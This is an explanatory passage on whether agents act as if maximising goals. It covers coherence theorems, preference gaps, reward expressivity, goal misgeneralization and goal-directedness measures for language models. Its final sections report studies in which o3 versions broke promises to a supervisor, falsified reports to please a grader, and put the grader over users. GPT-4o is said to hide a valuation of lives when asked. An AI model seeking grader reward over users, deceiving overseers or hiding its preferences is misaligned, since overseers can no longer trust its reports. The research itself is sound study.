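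We can also limit what the agent's values may depend on. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) considers agents in a world without chance and gives value only to the state in which the agent ends up. Suppose a delivery robot always ends its day at one of two depots and could reach either from anywhere in town. It goes to depot X from the north and to depot Y from the south. If both choices are optimal, X must be at least as good as Y and Y at least as good as X, so the two are equally good. Every policy is optimal when all final states are equally good, but if we require some to be better than others, no assignment of values makes this robot's behaviour optimal.

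The robot's behaviour fits the claim again if we let it value short journeys, since it may just go to the nearest depot. A comment on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* made the corresponding objection that we would need a separate argument to show that the utility functions of superintelligent machines belong to the restricted set. Bales suggested in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* that working out what goals, if any, such a system is likely to have may sometimes matter more than modelling its decision procedure.

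### Preferences with gaps

The argument also assumes that an agent which does not maximise expected utility risks losing something it wants. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, checked the theorems that people cite for this and found that none of them proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which show that people with inconsistent degrees of belief will accept bets that are sure to lose money, place no conditions on preferences. The complete class theorem links undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

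Thornley's main objection is to completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it choose the egg. If the extra dollar makes no difference, the agent has a preferential gap, meaning that it neither ranks one prize above the other nor ranks them as equal.

An agent with this gap might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. It can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It would then keep the album when offered the egg alone, because it has already given up the egg and the dollar. The agent never has to act against its preferences to follow this policy, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can plan ahead.

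This agent avoids dominated strategies but has no utility function for the three prizes. Treating each gap in its preferences as a tie would make the album exactly as good as both the egg and the egg with a dollar, but the agent prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone. A utility function for whole histories would still fit its behaviour, since a history includes what the agent has turned down.

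Yudkowsky used "coherence theorem" more loosely, for any result showing that agents that avoid some kind of self-defeating behaviour are consistent in some way. Such theorems exist, but completeness is still a substantive assumption, and Dastani and van der Torre built it into their theory by requiring a total priority order. If the clinic declined to rank privacy against diagnosis, its agent would have no preference between uploading with notices and not uploading, and adding a minor obligation that only one of these decisions meets would not create one.

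Maximising expected utility does not guarantee that an agent avoids dominated acts either. *Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) found that under Savage's axioms, an act can have the same expected utility as another act that gives a better result in every state. Suppose an agent is certain that someone will draw a positive whole number but gives each particular number probability 0. Savage's theory allows this because its probabilities need to add up only over finitely many events. Act *f* always has utility 0, and act *g* has utility 1/*n* if the number is *n*. Both acts have expected utility 0, although *g* gives a better result whichever number is drawn.

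*g* is better than *f* whatever the number is. But the numbers up to a million have a total probability of 0, and above a million *g* is worth less than a millionth. The expected utility of *g* is therefore at most a millionth, and by the same argument it is below any positive number. Both acts have expected utility 0, so a maximiser may choose *f*. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (2026) used this result against the common defence that expected utility protects an agent from exploitation. The result depends on infinitely many possibilities, so it matters less for an agent with few possible outcomes.

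### Choosing without probabilities

Some representation theorems in qualitative decision theory do put conditions on behaviour. Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz, in *On the Axiomatization of Qualitative Decision Criteria* (1997) and *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria* (2000), asked when we can model an agent as using a rule such as maximin. A maximin agent knows which states of the world are possible and picks the act whose worst result is best. The modeller is free to assign any value to each act in each state.

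She still cannot fit the maximin rule to every agent. Suppose a walker takes his umbrella when he knows it will rain and when he knows it will snow, but leaves it at home when he knows only that it will do one or the other. No assignment of values makes him a maximin agent, because if taking the umbrella had the better worst case in rain and in snow, it would also have the better worst case over both. He violates the condition that an agent which chooses the same act given each of two sets of possible states must also choose it given the two sets combined.

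With only two acts, this condition is sufficient as well as necessary. Suppose a different walker, who meets the condition, takes her umbrella when she has no information. There must be some state such that she takes the umbrella whenever that state is possible. Otherwise every state would belong to some set given which she leaves the umbrella, and by the condition she would leave it given all the states together. We give leaving the umbrella a disastrous result in that state, then repeat the step for the remaining states with milder results. For more than two acts, Brafman and Tennenholtz added a second condition that resembles transitivity.

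Some sensible agents break the first condition. Imagine three equally likely states and a bet that wins $3 in the second state and loses $2 in the other two. Someone who maximises her expected winnings accepts the bet if she learns that the state is the first or the second, because she would gain 50 cents on average. She also accepts if she learns that it is the second or the third. With no information she declines, because she would lose 33 cents on average. She is not a maximin agent under any assignment of values, so the theorem distinguishes between two reasonable ways of deciding.

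The two conditions that characterise maximin also characterise minimax regret and competitive ratio. Under minimax regret, an agent minimises how far it could fall short of the best available result. Competitive ratio measures that shortfall as a proportion. As with Zynda's alternative belief values, the agent's choices alone do not determine which rule it uses.

Lin (2013), in *Foundations of Everyday Practical Reasoning*, studied people who reason directly from what they believe. For example, they believe the grocery store is open today and will be closed tomorrow, so they go today. They prefer one act to another if they believe it will turn out better. If the two acts might turn out equally well, they prefer the one they believe will be better if the outcomes differ.

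Lin proved that, given a sufficiently varied set of outcomes, preferences come from reasoning of this kind exactly when they meet four conditions. Every act must be at least as good as itself, and preferences must be transitive. An act that does at least as well as another in every state must be at least as good overall. The last condition, which Lin called Qualitative Simplification, is that a comparison of two acts may depend only on which does better in each state, not on how much better.

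Maximin violates this condition. Suppose act *a* yields 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, while *b* yields 0 and 3. Maximin ranks *a* above *b*. Now suppose *a* yields 3 and 0, while *b* yields 2 and 1. Act *a* is still better in the first state and worse in the second, but maximin now ranks *b* above *a*.

An agent that picks whichever act does better in more states satisfies Qualitative Simplification but may violate transitivity:

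| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| *b* | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| *c* | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Here *a* beats *b* in two states, *b* beats *c* in two states, and *c* beats *a* in two states. If the states are equally likely, someone who believes any claim with a probability above 60 per cent will have these circular preferences. Lin's conditions therefore also restrict beliefs. In particular, a person who believes each of two claims must also believe that both are true, which high probability alone does not guarantee.

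Lin also worked out when such a person's preferences agree with expected utility. Let Δ be the largest difference in utility between any two outcomes and δ the smallest difference between outcomes of unequal utility. Everything she believes, including what she believes on a condition, must have a probability above

$$\frac{\Delta}{\Delta + \delta}$$

The threshold is two thirds if the outcomes have utilities 0, 5 and 10. It rises to about 99 per cent if the utilities are 0, 1 and 100, because a small chance of a large loss can then outweigh a likely small gain. A person whose beliefs exceed the threshold fits both descriptions.

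### What rewards cannot express

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trying to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is usually Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and the program's action in that state. David Abel and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), proved that some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward.

Two states and two actions are enough to show this. A hospital robot travels north along a corridor and then back south. It may keep left in both directions or keep right in both directions, since people can get used to either. It may not keep left one way and right the other. Write $r(N,L)$ for the reward for keeping left on the way north, and so on. The acceptable policies earn

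$$r(N,L) + r(S,L) \quad\text{and}\quad r(N,R) + r(S,R)$$

and the unacceptable ones earn

$$r(N,L) + r(S,R) \quad\text{and}\quad r(N,R) + r(S,L)$$

The two acceptable policies together earn the same total as the two unacceptable ones, because each pair contains all four rewards once. The acceptable policies therefore can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones, whatever rewards the designer picks.

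Abel and colleagues found the same limit when the designer ranks policies, or the paths a program might follow, instead of dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. They also gave efficient procedures for finding a suitable reward or establishing that none exists. So we can check, and sometimes refute, the claim that a robot acts as if it maximises a Markov reward.

The designer can avoid the limit by adding the side the robot last used to the description of the state and rewarding the robot for using that side again. But if she may add anything, she can include the robot's whole history, and she can then fit any policy by giving a reward of 1 for whatever action it prescribes. An obligation rule can cover the corridor case without extra memory. "Keep the same side in both directions" is a single obligation about the whole decision, and the robot meets it by keeping left both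 ways or right both ways.

Michael Bowling and colleagues, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), took up the idea that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising a total of rewards. They showed that this holds exactly when preferences among histories satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and one more. The extra axiom is about how a first step *t* affects the value of the history *h* that follows it. In terms of utilities, it requires that

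$$u(t \text{ followed by } h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where *r*(*t*) is the reward for the step and γ(*t*), which is never negative, sets how much the later history counts. The first step can make later differences matter less, but it cannot reverse them.

A tourist who likes variety violates this. She would rather spend an hour in a museum than in a park, but after a morning in the museum she would rather go to the park. If the museum has utility 3 and the park 2, after any first step the museum contributes 3γ and the park 2γ, so the museum always ranks higher. Her preferences are ordinary and express a sensible goal, to see different things.

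In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2023), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate found that a single Markov reward cannot express most tasks of the three kinds in the title. Modal tasks concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. For example, a designer might want a robot never to enter a room it could not leave, even if it would never try to leave.

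### Fixing the obligations in advance

The claim that an agent acts as if it maximises normative goals can be false only if we fix what the agent can decide, what it believes and which obligation rules apply to it before we look at its decision. If we also fix the priority order, the claim rules out more behaviour.

The clinic's agent can upload the records, not upload them or leave the matter open, and it has the same three options for notifying patients, which makes nine possible decisions. Suppose we hold fixed its beliefs and its obligations to keep records private (O1), notify patients of any sharing (O2) and get a diagnosis (O3).

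| What the claim requires | Decisions that fit |
|---|---|
| Optimal under some obligation rules of our choosing | all nine |
| Meets some goal set derived from O1, O2 and O3 | all nine |
| Optimal under some ranking of O1, O2 and O3 | {*u*, *i*}, {¬*u*}, {¬*u*, *i*}, {¬*u*, ¬*i*} |
| Optimal with O3 above O1 | {*u*, *i*} |
| Optimal with O1 above O3 | {¬*u*}, {¬*u*, *i*}, {¬*u*, ¬*i*} |

Five decisions are not optimal under any ranking. In two of them, {*u*} and {*u*, ¬*i*}, the agent uploads the records without committing itself to notices. Both leave O2 unreached, along with everything that uploading with notices leaves unreached. In the other three (the empty decision, {*i*} and {¬*i*}), the agent does not decide whether to upload. These leave O1 and O3 unreached, though the agent could meet either one without giving up anything else. So if we see the agent upload records and send no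 notices, we can reject the claim without knowing how the clinic ranks its obligations.

Fixing the rules is not enough to exclude {*u*} if any goal set derived from them is allowed. Dastani and van der Torre prove a second theorem, that a decision is feasible exactly when it meets some feasible goal set. Under {*u*}, the agent's only goal is "diagnosis", which it meets. The agent therefore acts as if it had a goal, but that goal comes from {*u*}, which is not optimal. The claim excludes {*u*} only if the goals must come from an optimal decision.

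If we don't know the agent's beliefs, we can't exclude {*u*} either. Suppose the agent believes that the diagnostic service notifies every patient automatically. It then expects uploading to lead to "notified" even if it sends no notice itself, so {*u*} leaves only O1 unreached. With O3 ranked above O1, the decision is optimal. Someone who sees the agent upload records without sending notices can still maintain the as-if claim by attributing this belief to the agent, unless she has other evidence about what it believes.

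We also have to fix what counts as the same decision. Suppose the agent uploads with notices on Monday and does not upload on Tuesday, with the same facts, beliefs and obligations. Each decision is optimal under some ranking, but no single ranking makes both optimal. Someone defending the as-if claim could add the day to the description and give the agent one obligation for Mondays and another for Tuesdays. With enough such additions, the agent again gets 1 for whatever it does.

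The as-if claim is easier to test with obligations than with desires, because someone other than the agent has often written the obligations down. An employee's contract specifies when she has to be at her desk, and a clinic's policy specifies when patients must be told about sharing. If an observer takes the goals from such documents before watching the agent, and doesn't change them afterwards, she can find that the agent does not act as if it were maximising them.

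## Whether as-if goals predict behaviour in new situations

Nobody has written down what a trained neural network is obliged to do, so an observer has to infer its goals from its past behaviour. She can test those goals only by using them to predict what it will do next. Suppose she has watched the clinic's agent upload records and send notices for a hundred patients, and the next patient brings a diagnosis from the family doctor. Several sets of obligations fit those hundred decisions, but only some of those sets would make the agent stop uploading now.

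An economist who treats goals as a summary of choices can wait to see more choices before saying anything about this patient. Someone who thinks goals cause choices, or who, like Dennett, attributes goals because they make behaviour predictable, expects the agent to keep pursuing the same goals when its circumstances change. Researchers have tested this expectation on trained AI systems, which they can put into any number of new situations.

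### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to play it, rewarding it only for reaching the coin. The levels varied, so the network could not memorise a route, but in every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

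The trained agent reliably reached the coin, and to an observer it acted as if it wanted the coin. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. The goals "get the coin" and "move right" had both fitted its behaviour throughout training.

A third goal, "go to the wall", fitted as well. To separate the last two goals, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right each time. But the network also had a part called the critic, which estimates how much reward to expect and helps to train the part that acts. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. The two parts therefore fitted different goals, neither of which was the coin,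 so someone who looks inside a trained system for its goal may find more than one candidate.

In another of their games, an agent had to collect keys to open chests and got a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys, though half of them were worthless. In training it had acted as if its goal was to open chests, but the goal of collecting keys better predicted its behaviour in the new situation.

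More varied training makes the intended goal a better guide to the agent's behaviour. When the coin was in a random place in just 2 per cent of the CoinRun training levels, the agent went for it far more often in new levels. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins wherever they were. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that another agent began to pursue the coin after further learning in levels where the coin had been moved, even though it got no information about rewards there.

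However, a designer can vary only the features she thinks of. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, so an observer who had credited it with the goal "reach the yellow line" could not have predicted its choice.

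### Goals and mistakes

Moving the coin was enough to show that the CoinRun agent was not pursuing it. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, described an ambiguity that remains even if an observer knows everything an agent would do in its environment. It arises because people make mistakes, so they do not always do what would get them what they want.

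Suppose the employee who starts work at nine arrives on time from Monday to Thursday and ten minutes late on Fridays. The natural explanation is that she wants to be on time and is careless on Fridays. But she might want to be late and fail four days a week, or she might have no particular goal and simply follow this routine.

Armstrong and Mindermann split each explanation into a reward function *R*, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases. The pair fits if the planner, given the reward function, produces the agent's policy π:

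$$p(R) = \pi$$

Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because some planner will always produce that policy from that reward. This is similar to giving an agent a reward of 1 for whatever it does, except that the planner, rather than the reward, is chosen to fit the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations, the usual way to exclude such cases, does not exclude them.

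They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Suppose the shortest program for the employee's policy takes 10,000 bits, and a simple extra instruction takes 50. Adding the instruction "apply the planner to the reward function" to any pair that fits gives us the policy. No such pair can be shorter than 9,950 bits, because we would then have a program for the policy shorter than 10,000 bits. The explanation that she wants nothing and follows a routine needs only the policy and an instruction to produce it regardless of the reward, which takes about 10,050 bits. This is within 100 bits of the simplest possible explanation.

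The explanation that she wants to be late is almost as simple as the natural one. To construct it, we take the natural pair of planner and rewards, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner reverse the signs back before it starts. The new pair produces the same behaviour and its program is only slightly longer, so preferring simpler explanations hardly helps us distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite.

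Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured that the natural explanation is considerably more complex than the empty ones, arguing that it has to specify people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A description of what these people want has to specify how much of each price was a mistake. What people consider a mistake also varies between cultures, and even for one person from one occasion to the next.

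An observer who knows the employee's whole policy can predict her behaviour without attributing goals to her, as long as nothing changes how she plans. If something improves her planning, the prediction depends on what she wants. If she wants to be on time, a reliable alarm clock should make her start arriving at nine on Fridays too. If she wants to be late and has been bad at it, better planning should make her late more often. An assistant trying to help her would work against her if it mistook one goal for the other.

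The same ambiguity affects CoinRun. After the coin moved, one could still have insisted that the agent wanted the coin but was bad at recognising it in unfamiliar places. Langosco and colleagues preferred "move right" because the agent was otherwise so competent. This is sensible, but it assumes that competence in one respect is evidence of competence in another. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because observation alone cannot supply them. They think that people must share many of them, since people often agree about what others want. The definition of a BO rational agent supplies the assumption by stipulating that the agent always makes optimal decisions.

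### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

If we make an assumption about an agent's mistakes, we can measure how much a goal helps us predict its behaviour. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared two explanations of how an object moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. If the object is an agent, it heads for one of the balloons and makes a wrong move with some fixed probability. If it is a device, its next move depends only on its last move and on what is directly in front of it. They gave each explanation a prior probability of one half and used Bayes' rule to update these probabilities after watching the object move.

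An object that went straight to the magenta balloon was about 940 times more likely under the agent explanation. One that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was still far more likely under the agent explanation. An object that ran in circles for 25 steps was hundreds of millions of times more likely under the device explanation. An object that turned whenever it met a wall also fit the device explanation much better, though by a somewhat smaller factor, even though one might have said it wanted to avoid walls.

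Whether an object looks like an agent or a device depends on which explanations the observer allows. For example, one object moved towards one balloon and then turned towards another. It looked like a device when the observer assumed that agents keep the same goal throughout, but like an agent when the observer allowed agents to change goals occasionally.

Langosco and colleagues used this test to check that an agent can pursue the wrong goal competently. When they moved the goal in a small maze and simulated an agent that still went to the old position, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent. When they moved the starting point instead and the simulated agent got stuck, the probability was about 0.07. The test distinguishes an agent with an unexpected goal from one that has stopped working, but only after someone moves the goal or the starting point.

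*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for how much better a given utility function predicts an agent's behaviour than random guessing does. To allow for imperfect agents, the method considers each level of success an agent could have and takes the most random behaviour that achieves it. It then uses whichever of these behaviours predicts the agent best.

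In their example, a mouse is equally likely to find cheese on its left or its right, and it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction from the hypothesis that it wants cheese is therefore a probability of 0.8 for going towards the cheese and 0.2 for going away. Guessing gives each 0.5. The score is the average gain in the logarithm of the probability:

$$0.8\,\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2\,\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} = 0.376 - 0.183 = 0.193$$

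A mouse that always went to the cheese would score ln 2, or about 0.693, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that avoided the cheese 80 per cent of the time would also score 0.193, because the score measures how well the cheese's location predicts where the mouse goes, not whether the mouse gets the cheese.

The score applies only to situations in which the agent has been observed. In the CoinRun training levels, the coin was at the right end of the level, so a utility function for reaching either would predict the same moves and get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a goal may predict behaviour well in one set of situations only because it correlates with the real goal there. They also found that the best-scoring goal can be narrower than the one the agent was optimal for. An agent that could get its reward in any of several squares went to the nearest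 ones, so its behaviour was also consistent with the goal of reaching only those squares.

An agent that never acts randomly gets the maximum score for the goal of performing its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this trivial result by scoring goals about the state of the world. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) propose a measure that is easier to compute, based on whether an agent's policy is nearly optimal for many reward functions that each reward only a few things.

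### Whether language models do their best

A language model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Only in the second case does the failure count against the claim that it acts as if it were pursuing the task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two with this score:

$$\frac{\text{actual result} - \text{result of random choices}}{\text{result with full use of ability} - \text{result of random choices}}$$

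In one task, a model was given three to five simulated blocks and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement contained a random error. To find out what the model was capable of, Everitt and colleagues also gave it the simpler task of estimating one block's height. They then simulated the towers it would have built if it had estimated every block that well. Suppose random pairs of blocks average 15 centimetres, the simulated towers average 17, and the model's actual towers average 16.5. The model gained 1.5 of the 2 centimetres it could have gained over random choice, so its score is 0.75.

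They tested eight models in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models did not fully use their abilities. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro's output included a note that it should probably measure each block several times, but it then measured each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

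An observer who had watched these models measure single blocks, and inferred that they aimed to measure heights accurately, would therefore have overestimated their performance in the larger task. The models may also have been pursuing other goals, since developers often train models to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. Everitt and colleagues tested only the goal in the instructions, and later models may behave differently. However, the ranking of the models was much the same across tasks, which suggests that how fully a model uses its abilities is a fairly stable trait.

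*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent's behaviour was robust to changes in its task that didn't affect the difficulty. But the agent was sensitive to goal-like cues that were irrelevant to the task. An observer who omits such cues from her description of the situation will therefore make some wrong predictions.

### Utility functions for language models

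Instead of giving a model a goal, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether models already have preferences that a utility function can describe. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They asked about each pair in both orders, then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome *x* varies randomly around an average μ(*x*) with variance σ²(*x*). The probability that the language model chooses *x* over *y* is

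$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s}\right)$$

Here *d* is the average for *x* minus the average for *y*, *s* is the square root of the sum of the two variances, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the language model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

A utility function need not fit a model's choices. A model that chose between each pair of outcomes at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, the figure was below 1 per cent. The fitted utilities also predicted choices that Mazeika and colleagues had left out of the fitting, and were more accurate for larger models. In larger models, the utility fitted to a gamble was closer to the average utility of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires.

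This is good evidence that the models answered questions of this kind as if they had a utility function. Predicting their behaviour in other situations is harder. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60 per cent of the time. So the utilities carried over to a new question format, but with many exceptions, and the test covered only what the models said they would do.

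"Utility Engineering" (Mazeika et al., 2025) calculates from GPT-4o's choices that the model would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The paper also notes that the model may deny any such preference when asked directly. Someone trying to predict how the model would allocate medical supplies therefore has two conflicting descriptions of its values, neither based on observing how it allocates resources.

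The format also hides the difference between a tie and a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. The models had to answer "A" or "B", so a model with no preference between two outcomes had no way to indicate this. If it always answered "A" in such cases, asking in both orders would produce an even split, which the fitted function treats as a tie even though the model might have a preferential gap.

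### Changing what a model believes about its grader

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a language model's answers. As long as the grader gives high scores to what the developers want, a model that tries to get high scores behaves just like one that tries to do what the developers want. The two goals coincide, as the coin and the end of the level did. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart.

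Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs about the grader's preferences by training them further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. They could not just describe the preferences in the prompt, because models may recognise this as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers trained two copies of each model. One copy learned, for example, that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones, and the other learned the reverse. If the first copy uses double marks much more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference.

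Both copies need to learn about two parties because, in early trials with documents about only one party, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. This made it impossible to tell which party the models were trying to please.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models whose goals they had chosen. They trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and the method mostly identified whom each version had been trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which appeared to favour the grader slightly in three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training and to the original model's tendency to favour the grader.

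They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from successive stages of one training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions acted more in line with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Their behaviour changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

Another test measured the model's honesty by making it promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its task.

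| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the model also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. Someone who saw the late version only when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty would have said that it acts as if it values keeping promises. That description would have been badly wrong about the same model when it held a different belief. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

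This is the most informative design for testing an as-if claim, because it changes only the thing on which two candidate goals differ and keeps the task the same. However, the growth over training comes from a single run, most of the tasks were short, and the extra training may have changed more than the intended beliefs. The design also does not establish why a model does what the grader rewards. High scores might be its final goal, or a way to avoid being modified so that it can pursue some other goal. These two possibilities could lead to different behaviour when no grader is present.

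### Rules that a designer can run on new facts

The designer of the clinic's agent can predict its decisions without any of these methods. To work out what it will do with a patient who already has a diagnosis, or in a situation that has never occurred, she changes the facts and finds the optimal decision.

Her prediction comes from the rules, not the agent's earlier goals. In Dastani and van der Torre's theorem, each optimal decision yields a new set of goals, so the theorem doesn't imply that goals carry over to new facts.

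The designer can still be wrong if a bug makes the program break its rules. She may also predict a decision correctly but misjudge its consequences. If the diagnostic service starts selling records and no belief rule mentions this, she can correctly predict that the agent will keep uploading, but neither she nor the agent can learn from those rules what will happen to the patients.

Now suppose the clinic replaces this agent with a neural network trained on the hundred past decisions. The network has no list of obligations to follow. To find out whether it protects privacy, seeks diagnoses or merely uploads records, the clinic should first write down what each description predicts, so that nobody can adjust the goals after the test. It should then add a family doctor's diagnosis to some files. A network that protects privacy will stop uploading these files, while one that merely uploads records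 will keep uploading them.

The clinic must also check that the network can recognise a diagnosis in a file and can withhold records. Otherwise the network might upload records by mistake, and the clinic would learn little about its goals. A network that only seeks diagnoses has no reason to prefer either option, so it might vary its choice or always pick the first one listed. To detect this, the clinic would have to test many files and vary the order of the options. It should also avoid making the files look like a test.

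Evidence from inside the network would help show that a goal helps cause the network's behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on its model Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The clinic could likewise look for whatever represents "this patient already has a diagnosis" in its network, suppress it, and see whether the network starts uploading those records again.

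If all these tests agreed, the clinic could reasonably expect the network to protect privacy in similar cases. It would have less reason to expect this in situations the tests had not included, such as an emergency. It would also have to repeat the tests whenever it trained the network further, since the early and late versions of o3, which came from the same training run, responded very differently to the same beliefs.
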